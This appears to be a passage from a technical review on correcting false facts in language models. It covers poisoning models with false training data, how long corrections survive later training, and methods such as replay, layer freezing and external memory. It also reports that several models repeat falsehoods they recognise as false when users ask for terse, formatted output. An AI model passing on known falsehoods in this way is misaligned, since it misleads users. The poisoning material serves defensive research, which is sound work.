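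The poisoned models had first trained on the false statements. After the correction, they preferred the true capital in 96.4 to 100 percent of direct comparisons, but their answers led to it on only 10.8 percent of boards, slightly below the 12.5 percent expected from random picks. The clean models scored 88.4 percent on the boards after the same correction.

Before the correction, the poisoned models' answers still led to the true capital on 81.1 to 93.5 percent of boards, even though the models preferred the false capital when asked directly. They lost most of their ability to play the game during the training that restored the right answers.

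Additional training of any kind might have caused this loss, so Tian and Rizoiu also gave copies of both models the same amount of "replay", which is training on background text without statements about the 11 capitals. Let *G* be accuracy in the game, with *P* for a model that started out poisoned and *A* for one that started out clean. The effect of correcting a poisoned model, beyond the effects of extra training and of correction in general, is

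$$\Delta=\left(G_P^{\text{correction}}-G_P^{\text{replay}}\right)-\left(G_A^{\text{correction}}-G_A^{\text{replay}}\right)$$

Δ would be about zero if correction did no more harm to a poisoned model than to a clean one. It was −67.3, −27.3 and −72.4 points in the three runs, so the loss depended on whether the model had been poisoned as well as on the correction.

The middle run is less clear than the other two. The published ranges imply that its poisoned model scored at most about 62 percent after replay, although all the poisoned models had scored above 80 percent before it. Further training without the correction also did considerable damage in that run.

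Replay left the false answers in place. In a related experiment, answers that began with the false city rose from 121 to 146 out of 165 after replay. Truthful correction removed such answers, and in two larger models the correction lasted. After correction, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B trained on another 512,000 tokens that never mentioned the corrected facts, and neither repeated a false capital in any of 48 checks. Each result comes from one training run, but few experiments test how a true correction withstands later training on unrelated text.

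### Damaged use or continued belief

Like the warehouse readers, the corrected models could give the right information and still go wrong when they had to use it. But the readers' errors referred to the paint and gas. If the models had shown the same continued influence, their answers should have led the program to the old false capital.

Decisions rarely changed to match the corrected answer. On 696 of 825 boards, the model preferred the true capital in all five forms of the direct question, but the program still picked the wrong card. The program picked the old false capital on only 25 boards (3 percent), compared with about 103 expected from random picks.

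On yes-or-no questions, the corrected models answered "true" 50.1 percent of the time when that was right and 49.0 percent of the time when it was wrong, so their answers barely depended on which answer was right. Some questions put the true and false capitals in the same group, so the right answer is the same whichever one the model believes. After correction, the poisoned models got 39.1 percent of these right, compared with 86.1 percent for the clean models. A lingering belief in the false capital can't explain that difference. The models seem to have lost the ability to use what they knew about capitals in this kind of question.

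The warehouse readers in the 1992 experiment showed no sign of such damage. Students who read the correction remembered the rest of the reports as well as the control group did, and they could still reason about the fire, but they used the wrong cause.

How the false statements enter the training data may matter a lot. In a second study, Tian and Rizoiu kept the true statements in the data and added the false ones beside them. After correction, both the poisoned and clean models preferred the true capital in 98.8 percent of comparisons, and the poisoned models' accuracy in the game fell only from 88.8 to 82.7 percent. The two studies also differed in other ways, including which false capital each country received, so keeping the true statements may not fully explain the different results.

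This second study found more signs of the old falsehood. The corrected poisoned models made 143 errors, and 31 of them led to the false capital, compared with about 20 expected if wrong picks were random. These models also preferred the truth much less strongly than the clean models did. When the prompt told them to use the false capital, the corrected models did so on 125 of 165 boards and the clean models on 72. These results look more like continued influence, though the corrected models usually still favored the truth over the falsehood.

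The evidence for severe loss after correction comes from three training runs of one model with 1.5 billion weights. Tian and Rizoiu tried other models and other kinds of facts, but in most cases even the clean models could not play the game well enough to qualify. When they corrected Llama 3.1 8B, the clean copies also lost much of their ability, so the loss can't be attributed to the poisoning. Nobody has yet shown the same damage in larger models. A developer can easily check for it, though, by giving the corrected model and an uncorrected copy questions whose right answer is the same under the old belief and the new one.

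### Losing the number but keeping the story

The bushfire posts contained two errors, the number 183 and the claim that police had made arrests for arson. Models trained on the posts asserted such arrests in 15 answers, 13 of which came from prompts that did not mention arson. Only seven of the 15 gave the number as 183. Others gave 13, 18 or 133, so a developer who searched for "183" would have missed more than half of the false accounts.

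To separate the two errors, Tian and Rizoiu wrote new training passages that varied the number and the wording independently. Each row of the table covers 12 answers.

| Training passages | Asserted arson arrests | Gave the number 183 |
|---|---|---|
| 24 people charged | 0% | 0% |
| 24 arrests for arson | 58.3% | 0% |
| 183 people charged | 0% | 41.7% |
| 183 arrests for arson | 66.7% | 41.7% |

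The models learned the arrest story from the wording, even when the number was right. Models trained on the arrest wording never said anyone had been charged over fires allegedly lit on purpose, while those trained on the other wording said so in at least half their answers. Correcting only the number could therefore produce a model that reports 24 arson arrests, so developers need to correct the wording too.

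Tian and Rizoiu also tested decisions that depended on how many people police had charged over deliberately lit fires. They asked for the number, then checked whether the answer exceeded 50 and whether it exceeded 100. The true figure exceeds neither. From about a quarter of the way through training on the false posts to the end, answers of 183 fell from 22 to 3 out of 48, but wrong decisions rose from 78 to 86 out of 96. Of the 22 early answers of 183, 15 changed to 133, which also exceeds both thresholds.

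Tian and Rizoiu compare this to a theory that people remember the gist of a message longer than its exact details. The evidence for the models is mixed. The false posts made decisions worse, but they don't explain all of the drift, because models trained only on neutral text also drifted towards 133, and their wrong decisions rose from 55 to 68. Even the models trained on corrected versions of the posts made 48 wrong decisions, and none of the models gave the right figure at the end.

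The experiment shows that a false story can outlast its most recognisable detail. It does not show continued influence in the strict sense, because nobody corrected the models after they had learned the falsehood. However, when Tian and Rizoiu explained the legal categories in the prompt, all 12 answers from the models trained on false posts dropped the arrest claim.

Johnson and Seifert's students benefited from an alternative explanation, but these experiments did not test whether models do too. A test using the bushfires would compare documents that only deny the arson story with documents that also explain what did cause the fires.

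### When a task suppresses the correction

A model may also know that a claim is false but leave it uncorrected because the user has asked for something else. In *Knowing but Not Correcting*, Chen, Lin and colleagues tested eight models on requests that each contained a false claim. When asked to describe the features of Tesla's Model S when it launched in 2008, DeepSeek-V3.2 pointed out that deliveries began in 2012. When the same request came from a user who was writing a literature review and wanted formal prose in a set format with nothing extra, the model wrote about a 2008 debut.

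The researchers gave each model the request on its own, then in up to ten versions with different combinations of background, format and instructions about what to leave out. They counted a correction as suppressed if the model corrected the falsehood in the bare request but fully accepted it in at least one of the other versions. By that measure, the eight models suppressed between 19 and 90 percent of their corrections.

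This measure makes the problem look more common than it would be in a single request, because one failure in ten attempts is enough to count. A separate test that put all the elements into one request gives a better idea of how often a user would receive the falsehood. The table shows five of the models.

| Model | Corrected the bare request | Suppressed in at least one of up to ten versions | Accepted the falsehood in the single full request |
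|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 96.3% | 89.6% | 30.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 93.7% | 84.0% | 60.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 80.0% | 82.9% | 58.3% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 92.0% | 81.2% | 50.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 99.0% | 31.0% | 4.0% |

Even by the second measure, most of these models often passed along falsehoods they would have corrected if asked directly. Newer models have since replaced them and may do better.

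Ordinary instructions about the output had more effect than the user's background. On average, asking the model to add nothing beyond the task raised full acceptance of the falsehood by 10.1 percentage points, and a length limit raised it by 8.9. Describing who the user was and what the text was for raised it by only 0.4. In some models, limits of 1,000 words or more did about as much harm as limits of 50, so lack of space alone doesn't explain the effect of length limits. More explicit instructions could have much larger effects. GPT-5.1 accepted 18.3 percent of the falsehoods under a mild instruction to add nothing extra, and 61.0 percent when the user also said there was no need to verify the basics.

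The researchers conclude that the models still detect the error but do not act on it. In 134 pairs of requests to Qwen3.5-9B, the model's internal states at the false claim were almost identical with and without the surrounding task, and its uncertainty about the words of the claim was very similar. This evidence is weaker than it seems because the model reads from left to right, so instructions after the claim can't change its internal state at the claim. The comparison also left out true claims, so it doesn't show whether the signal reflected falsehood at all.

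Changing the model's internal activity provides better evidence that the knowledge was still available. The researchers calculated the average difference between the model's internal states when it corrected a claim and when it complied, then added that difference to its states while it answered. The model then corrected 58.2 percent of the claims it had previously accepted, compared with 20.5 percent when it was simply instructed to check facts. The adjustment also lowered the model's score on a test of knowledge and reasoning from 77.6 to 61.0 percent.

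These failures only partly resemble continued influence. Johnson and Seifert's students drew on a falsehood from memory, whereas here the user supplied it in the request. The models had also learned the true facts in ordinary training, so the results don't show how well a later correction would work. It might work less well if the model holds the corrected fact less firmly.

A developer could ask the model to summarize in 50 words, for a report, how police arrested 183 arsonists, and make the same request with the correct police figures as a control. If the model writes the false summary but still answers 24 when asked directly for the number, the developer needs to change how the model handles such requests.

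## Making a correction last

A correction that later training erases needs a different remedy from one that fails when a user argues against it. Most of the remedies researchers have tested protect the weights during training, and fewer deal with contrary prompts or long conversations. A developer can also store the correction outside the weights.

### Keeping layers fixed

If later training damages the layers that hold an edit, a developer could leave those layers untrained. Wen and Zhang tried this with GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers. They edited single facts in layer 1, then trained only the layers after the 10th, 20th, 30th or 40th. More edits survived as they kept more layers fixed. When they trained only the layers after the 40th, the edited facts lasted as well as facts from pretraining, and the pretraining facts did no worse than usual. In another test, they edited layer 10 and then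 trained only five neighbouring layers at a time. The fewest edits survived when those five were centred on the edited layer.

Cheng and colleagues found, however, that training only the unedited layers of Llama 2 still removed many edits. The position of the trained layers may explain the difference. A layer's output depends only on that layer and the ones before it, so when Wen and Zhang froze the first 40 layers, a prompt produced exactly the same internal state at layer 40 as it had right after the edit. Training could change only how the last few layers used that state.

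Cheng and colleagues made 100 or 1,000 edits at once, while Wen and Zhang tested one fact at a time. Cheng's team also trained all the unedited layers, probably including some before the edited ones, so the key that reached the edited matrix could change. A developer should therefore freeze every layer up to the last edited one, although nobody has compared the two approaches directly.

Freezing the edited layers leaves fewer layers that can learn a new task. Wen and Zhang needed more passes through the data to reach the same score on the new task, and they warn that the method fails once every layer contains edits. In Cheng and colleagues' test, the model with frozen edited layers scored 80.6 percent on the new task after 100 edits and 72.5 percent after 1,000.

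Sparse memory fine-tuning applies the same idea on a finer scale. It adds layers of many small memory entries, and each training step changes only the entries that the current examples use most. In *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2025), models trained this way learned single facts better than models trained with LoRA or full fine-tuning, and lost much less general knowledge and maths ability. Gupta, Shah and colleagues repeated the method on a model with half a billion weights in *Sparse Memory Finetuning as a Low-Forgetting Alternative to LoRA and Full Finetuning* (2026). The model's scores on two tests of forgetting stayed within about a point of the original, but its accuracy on medical exam questions rose by only 2.5 points, less than with the other methods. Both papers tested forgetting on general abilities, so they don't show whether earlier corrections would survive.

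### Teaching later facts differently

When later training consists of more corrections, the best-supported way to make each correction last is to teach it with varied examples. In O'Neill and colleagues' crossed design, this raised accuracy on an earlier fact by 37.6 points.

Training examples can help a model use a fact without working through its consequences. Training on 24 differently worded prompts that only recalled or restated a fact shrank the gap between stating it and using it from 27.4 to 5.4 points. Training eight times as long on one repeated sentence did not consistently improve the model's use of the fact.

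That gap can also give early warning of forgetting. O'Neill and colleagues compared 15 combinations of training data, training method and type of weight update. Combinations with a larger gap after training on one fact tended to have lower accuracy on earlier facts after training on twenty (a rank correlation of −0.68, with a 95 percent interval from −0.88 to −0.29). A developer can therefore test a method on a few facts before using it for hundreds.

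Forcing successive updates apart helped much less. O-LoRA adds a penalty to the ordinary training error when it trains the *k*-th set of LoRA weights:

$$\mathcal{L}_k=\mathcal{L}_{\text{train}}+\lambda\sum_{i<k}\left\|A_iA_k^{\top}\right\|^2$$

Each matrix *A* contains the input directions to which one update responds. The penalty is zero when the new directions are perpendicular to all earlier ones, and λ sets its strength. O'Neill and colleagues applied it to two kinds of attention matrix. On a scale from 0 to 1, it reduced the average overlap between updates from 0.0076 to 0.0029. After twenty facts, accuracy on questions that required using earlier facts was 46.7 percent with the penalty and 44.4 percent without it. The overlap was below 0.01 even without the penalty, so it was probably not the main reason the facts interfered with each other.

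### Mixing old corrections into new training

Replay means adding some of the old training examples to the new ones. A simplified calculation for a single training step shows why it can help. If *g* is the gradient of the error on a set of examples and η is the step size, training on new examples changes the error on the old ones by about

$$\Delta L_{\text{old}}\approx-\eta\,g_{\text{new}}^{\top}g_{\text{old}}$$

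Training on new data increases the error on old facts when the gradients for the two point in opposing directions. Adding old examples to the new data turns the combined gradient towards the gradient for the old facts. This is only a rough guide, because a model that has learned the old facts almost perfectly has a gradient close to zero on them.

Chen, Geng and colleagues (2024) tested replay on Llama 3 8B in *Continual Memorization of Factoids in Language Models*. They trained the model on 2,000 facts until it could recall them all, then trained it either on other facts or on chat, code and maths. The facts were random pairs of codes, or answers to questions the model could not answer beforehand, taken from the question collections PopQA and TriviaQA. For replay, they mixed 10 percent of the original facts into the later training.

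They also tested a method called REMIX, which replays none of the original facts. It mixes random words into the first round of training and general text into the second. The table shows how many of the original facts the model still recalled, averaged over several later datasets.

| Original facts | Later training | Nothing added | Replay | REMIX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random codes | Other facts | 17.8% | 41.6% | 67.4% |
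| PopQA | Other facts | 46.0% | 64.8% | 85.7% |
| TriviaQA | Other facts | 37.8% | 57.8% | 88.4% |
| Random codes | Chat, code and maths | 38.9% | 83.9% | 60.8% |
| PopQA | Chat, code and maths | 58.4% | 96.0% | 73.8% |
| TriviaQA | Chat, code and maths | 57.9% | 94.4% | 62.0% |

The replay experiments had their own baselines, up to 14 points higher than those in the table. Even so, replay worked very well when the later training was on other kinds of task, while REMIX did better when the later training was on more facts. The published summary gives a smaller advantage for REMIX on the random codes, 53.2 against 41.6 percent, but its REMIX average includes a harder dataset that the replay average leaves out.

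Replaying 1 percent of the random codes raised recall after chat, code and maths training from 40 to 74 percent. Those 20 pairs contained no information about the other 1,980, so the model must have retained many of the pairs it seemed to have forgotten.

Chen and colleagues trained the models unusually hard so that they would forget. Without REMIX, the models' scores on MMLU, a four-option test, ended at 17.5 to 19 percent, below the 25 percent expected from guessing. Ordinary updates should do less damage. REMIX triples the amount of training text, and its benefit depends on when each kind of text is added. Adding general text in the first round instead of the second cut recall of TriviaQA facts, measured after later factual training, from 39.8 to 8.8 percent. In Mistral 7B, which forgot less without REMIX, adding it sometimes made recall slightly worse.

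A developer with 200 corrections can replay all of them instead of a tenth. Chen and colleagues did not test that much replay, but it would train the model on every correction again. The developer should keep the test questions out of the replayed examples. Otherwise, a right answer might show only that the model has memorised the test.

Replay can also preserve the model's predictions as well as its answers. *Forgetting in Language Models* describes a method that keeps a frozen copy of the model and penalises the model in training for departing from the copy's predictions on replayed text:

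$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{new}}+\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}\big(P_{\text{frozen}}\,\|\,P_{\text{current}}\big)$$

The copy can write this text itself, given only the marker that opens a document. When a Llama model with a billion weights learned a language for designing computer chips, this penalty almost eliminated the drop in its scores on tests of science and general knowledge. Ordinary training on substitute web text made the drop larger. The method works less well in a small model trained on so much text that it has little spare capacity, because the model can't learn new material without losing some of the old.

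To protect corrections, a developer should freeze the copy after making them, because an earlier copy would pull the model back towards its errors. In Chen and colleagues' tests, a penalty for departing from the original model's predictions did not consistently help. The developer should also include text about the corrected facts, since text that the model generates freely would rarely mention details such as the number of people charged over a particular set of fires.

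### Reapplying corrections after an update

The simplest remedy is to repeat the correction after an update damages it. Cheng and colleagues count this among the drawbacks of fragile edits, because a company would have to re-edit every version it fine-tunes.

The developer should wait until the update is complete before deciding which corrections to reapply. Palit and colleagues found that recall can collapse early in training and then return without any replay. Reapplying a correction also changes the weights again, which may disturb the corrections that survived. It is therefore safer to reapply the failed corrections together, with varied examples, and to replay the working ones alongside them.

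Developers may need to keep reapplying a correction for as long as they keep updating the model. When people read the same COVID-19 fact-checks twice, the second reading restored the effect but did not make it last longer. It is unclear whether repeating a correction to a model makes it last longer.

### Preparing an edit for contrary prompts

Park and colleagues, who showed that a sentence about the old answer can undo an edit, also designed a method called CoRE to prevent this. CoRE builds on MEMIT, which already puts different texts in front of the statement while it searches for an internal state that produces the new answer. But these texts begin with words such as "The" or "Because" and have little to do with the fact.

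CoRE builds these texts from the subject, the old answer and the new answer. For the edit to Michael Jordan's sport, for example, it would practise with text about basketball in front of the statement. It also adds a penalty to MEMIT's search:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{prefix}}=\frac{\lambda}{LD}\sum_{\ell}\sum_{i<j}\left\|h_i^{\ell}-h_j^{\ell}\right\|^2$$

Here *h* is the model's internal state at layer ℓ when text *i* or *j* comes first, *L* is the number of layers included and *D* is the length of each state. The penalty is small when the model processes the edited fact similarly whatever text comes first, so it discourages edits that work only after particular texts.

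The table compares the two methods after 1,000 edits, again counting any reply that includes the old answer as a failure.

| Text before the statement | Llama 3, MEMIT | Llama 3, CoRE | Mistral, MEMIT | Mistral, CoRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.9% | 92.4% | 86.5% | 88.3% |
| Contains the old answer | 46.4% | 55.4% | 50.5% | 63.0% |
| Contains a word linked to the old answer | 72.7% | 83.1% | 71.0% | 79.8% |

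The last row is better evidence that the method generalises, because CoRE's practice texts contained the old answers but were not built from the linked words. When a sentence with a linked word came in a user's message, success rose from 73.9 to 84.9 percent. CoRE did about as much damage as MEMIT to unrelated facts and general abilities. Even with CoRE, more than a third of the edits failed when the old answer was mentioned. Park and colleagues did not test whether CoRE's edits survive later fine-tuning or a user who keeps arguing.

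When a user keeps disputing the model's answer, the more promising remedies are a system prompt that stresses accuracy and training that rewards the model both for keeping correct answers and for accepting good evidence.

### Reminders in long conversations

A developer can repeat a correction during a conversation so that it is never far back in the context. Dongre and colleagues tested reminders in their simulated shops and airlines by telling the model playing the customer its goal again at the fourth and seventh turns.

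Averaged over all turns, the reminders reduced the models' divergence from GPT-4.1, the reference model, by 6 to 12 percent. Another model judged how well the replies fitted the customer's profile and goal, and its scores rose by 16 to 27 percent. For Llama 3.1 70B, they rose from 2.69 to 3.42 out of 5. The similarity in meaning between the models' replies and the reference hardly changed. In some cases the drift resumed after a reminder. The paper also gives a second set of results with much higher judge scores and smaller gains, but does not explain the difference.

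These reminders were about goals, not facts, so they are only indirect evidence that a repeated correction would hold. A reminder about the bushfires should give the police figure without mentioning 183, since a late mention of an old value can make the model return to it. Reminders also use up context, and a wrong or outdated one would repeat its error throughout the conversation.

### Keeping corrections outside the weights

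Some editing methods avoid overwriting by leaving the original weights unchanged. SERAC, which Eric Mitchell and colleagues introduced in 2022, stores each correction as an example in a separate memory. A classifier predicts whether a question falls within the scope of any stored correction. If it does, a second model answers using the most relevant correction. Otherwise, the original model answers.

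GRACE, from 2023, stores pairs of keys and values at one layer of the model. When the model's internal state comes close enough to a stored key, GRACE replaces the layer's output with the corresponding value. WISE, from 2024, copies one of the model's weight matrices, trains each batch of edits on a partly different set of weights in the copy, and then merges the results.

These methods differ in how well they should withstand an update. Fine-tuning the main model does not affect SERAC's memory or classifier, but it can shift the internal states that GRACE compares with its keys. A correction stored in GRACE may then no longer match the question it was meant for.

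Current systems more often store corrections as text, in a search index or an assistant's saved notes, and add the relevant entries to the context. A developer can then inspect, date or delete a correction without training the model, and keep using the same text after replacing the model. *InstructReplay* (2026) cites earlier work in which retrieval worked better than fine-tuning on unlabelled text for giving models new knowledge.

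An outside store can still fail if the system does not find the right entry, or if the model finds it but does not believe it. Let *f* be the share of questions for which the system finds the entry, *u* the model's accuracy when it has the entry, and *w* its accuracy without it. Overall accuracy is then

$$a=fu+(1-f)w$$

In O'Neill and colleagues' tests, the original model answered 91 percent of questions about invented facts acceptably when the fact was in its prompt, and 4 percent when it wasn't. If a search system found the right fact for 90 percent of the questions, the model would answer about 82 percent acceptably (0.9 × 0.91 + 0.1 × 0.04).

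Questions about consequences are probably the hardest to match with an entry. A request to plan a fire-prevention budget may not mention arrests, so a search might miss the police figures. The system may also find the right entry alongside several false ones, and the model may then follow the majority.

Whether a model believes an entry also depends on the model and the prompt. In-context editing succeeded at most 1 percent of the time in Park and colleagues' tests, which used strict scoring. O'Neill and colleagues got a much higher figure with a newer model and more lenient grading. It makes sense to put an important correction in both the weights and a store, so that one can compensate if the other fails.

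### A test plan for 200 corrections

Suppose a company has found 200 factual errors in its model, including the bushfire figure. Before correcting them, the company writes the test questions and keeps them out of the training data. It also keeps an uncorrected copy of the model and gives that copy every later update.

| Stage | Test | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Before correcting | Confirm that the model gets all 200 facts wrong | 200 similar facts that it gets right |
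| After writing | Ask a plain question, a paraphrase and a question about a consequence | The uncorrected copy |
| After each model update | Ask the same questions again in a fresh context | The uncorrected copy after the same update, and the known facts |
| Contrary prompt | A user insists on the old answer | The same conversation without the objection, and another with a genuine new source |
| Long context | Fifty pages that repeat the old claim | Fifty neutral pages |
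| Decision task | A choice that depends on the corrected fact | A choice with the same right answer under either belief |

All the counts that follow are invented to show the calculations. On the plain questions, the two copies give these numbers of right answers.

| | Right after writing | After the update |
|---|---|---|
| Corrected copy | 184 of 200 | 150 of 200 |
| Uncorrected copy | 12 of 200 | 16 of 200 |

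The uncorrected copy gets a few right because its answers vary between attempts. Retention is

$$R=\frac{150-16}{184-12}=\frac{134}{172}\approx0.78$$

Of the 184 corrections that worked at first, 42 now fail, so the edit flip ratio is 42/184, or 23 percent. Of the 16 that had failed, 8 now work, so the number of working corrections fell by only 34. If the model still gets 192 of the 200 known facts right, it has lost 4 percent of them, and the corrections are much less stable than its other knowledge.

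To find a confidence interval for retention, the developer compares the two copies on each fact. Let *a* be 1 if only the corrected copy was right at the first test, −1 if only the uncorrected copy was right, and 0 otherwise. Let *b* be the same score after the update. Suppose the 200 facts divide as follows, with no negative scores.

| First score, *a* | Later score, *b* | Number of facts |
|---|---|---|
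| 1 | 1 | 126 |
| 1 | 0 | 46 |
| 0 | 1 | 8 |
| 0 | 0 | 20 |

The 46 facts in the second row are the 42 that flipped and 4 that the uncorrected copy has also started to get right. The approximate standard error is

$$SE=\frac{\sqrt{\sum_i(b_i-Ra_i)^2}}{\sum_i a_i}=\frac{\sqrt{126(1-R)^2+46R^2+8}}{172}\approx0.038$$

The 95 percent interval is *R* ± 1.96 × *SE*, or about 70 to 85 percent. The developer could instead estimate the interval by drawing 200 facts at random from the list, allowing repeats, recalculating *R*, and doing this thousands of times. O'Neill and colleagues resampled facts in this way to calculate their intervals. Either interval reflects differences between facts but not between training runs, so an important result is worth repeating with a second run.

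The developer then puts the 150 corrections that still work through the harder tests.

| Test | Right answers out of 150 |
|---|---|
| Same conversation without an objection | 146 |
| User insists on the old answer | 119 |
| After fifty neutral pages | 140 |
| After fifty pages repeating the old claim | 112 |
| Decision with the same answer under either belief | 141 |
| Decision that depends on the correction | 105 |

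When the user insists, the model gives 27 fewer correct answers, a drop of 18 percentage points. Adding fifty neutral pages to the short conversation reduces the number of correct answers by only 6, while repeating the old claim reduces it by another 28. Removing false documents from the search results would therefore help more than shortening the context.

The decision results suggest that the model can handle such choices but often fails to use the corrected fact. The decisions that depend on the fact may just be harder, though, so the developer should test the model with the fact stated in the prompt. If the model then chooses correctly, it probably needs more training documents about the fact's consequences.

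The developer should set the rule for reapplying corrections before seeing the results. One reasonable rule is to reapply any correction that fails the plain question twice after an update is complete, and to change the next update if the lower end of the retention interval is below 80 percent. The right threshold depends on how much harm a wrong answer could do.

In this example the lower end is 70 percent, so the developer adds varied examples of all 200 corrections to the next round of training data. The 42 flipped corrections need reapplying if they fail again, and the 8 that have never worked need better documents. The developer then retests all 200 corrections and the known facts, because the repairs may have damaged other corrections or facts. If the errors are harmless enough, the developer could leave ten randomly chosen failures alone until the next test to see how many recover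 without help.
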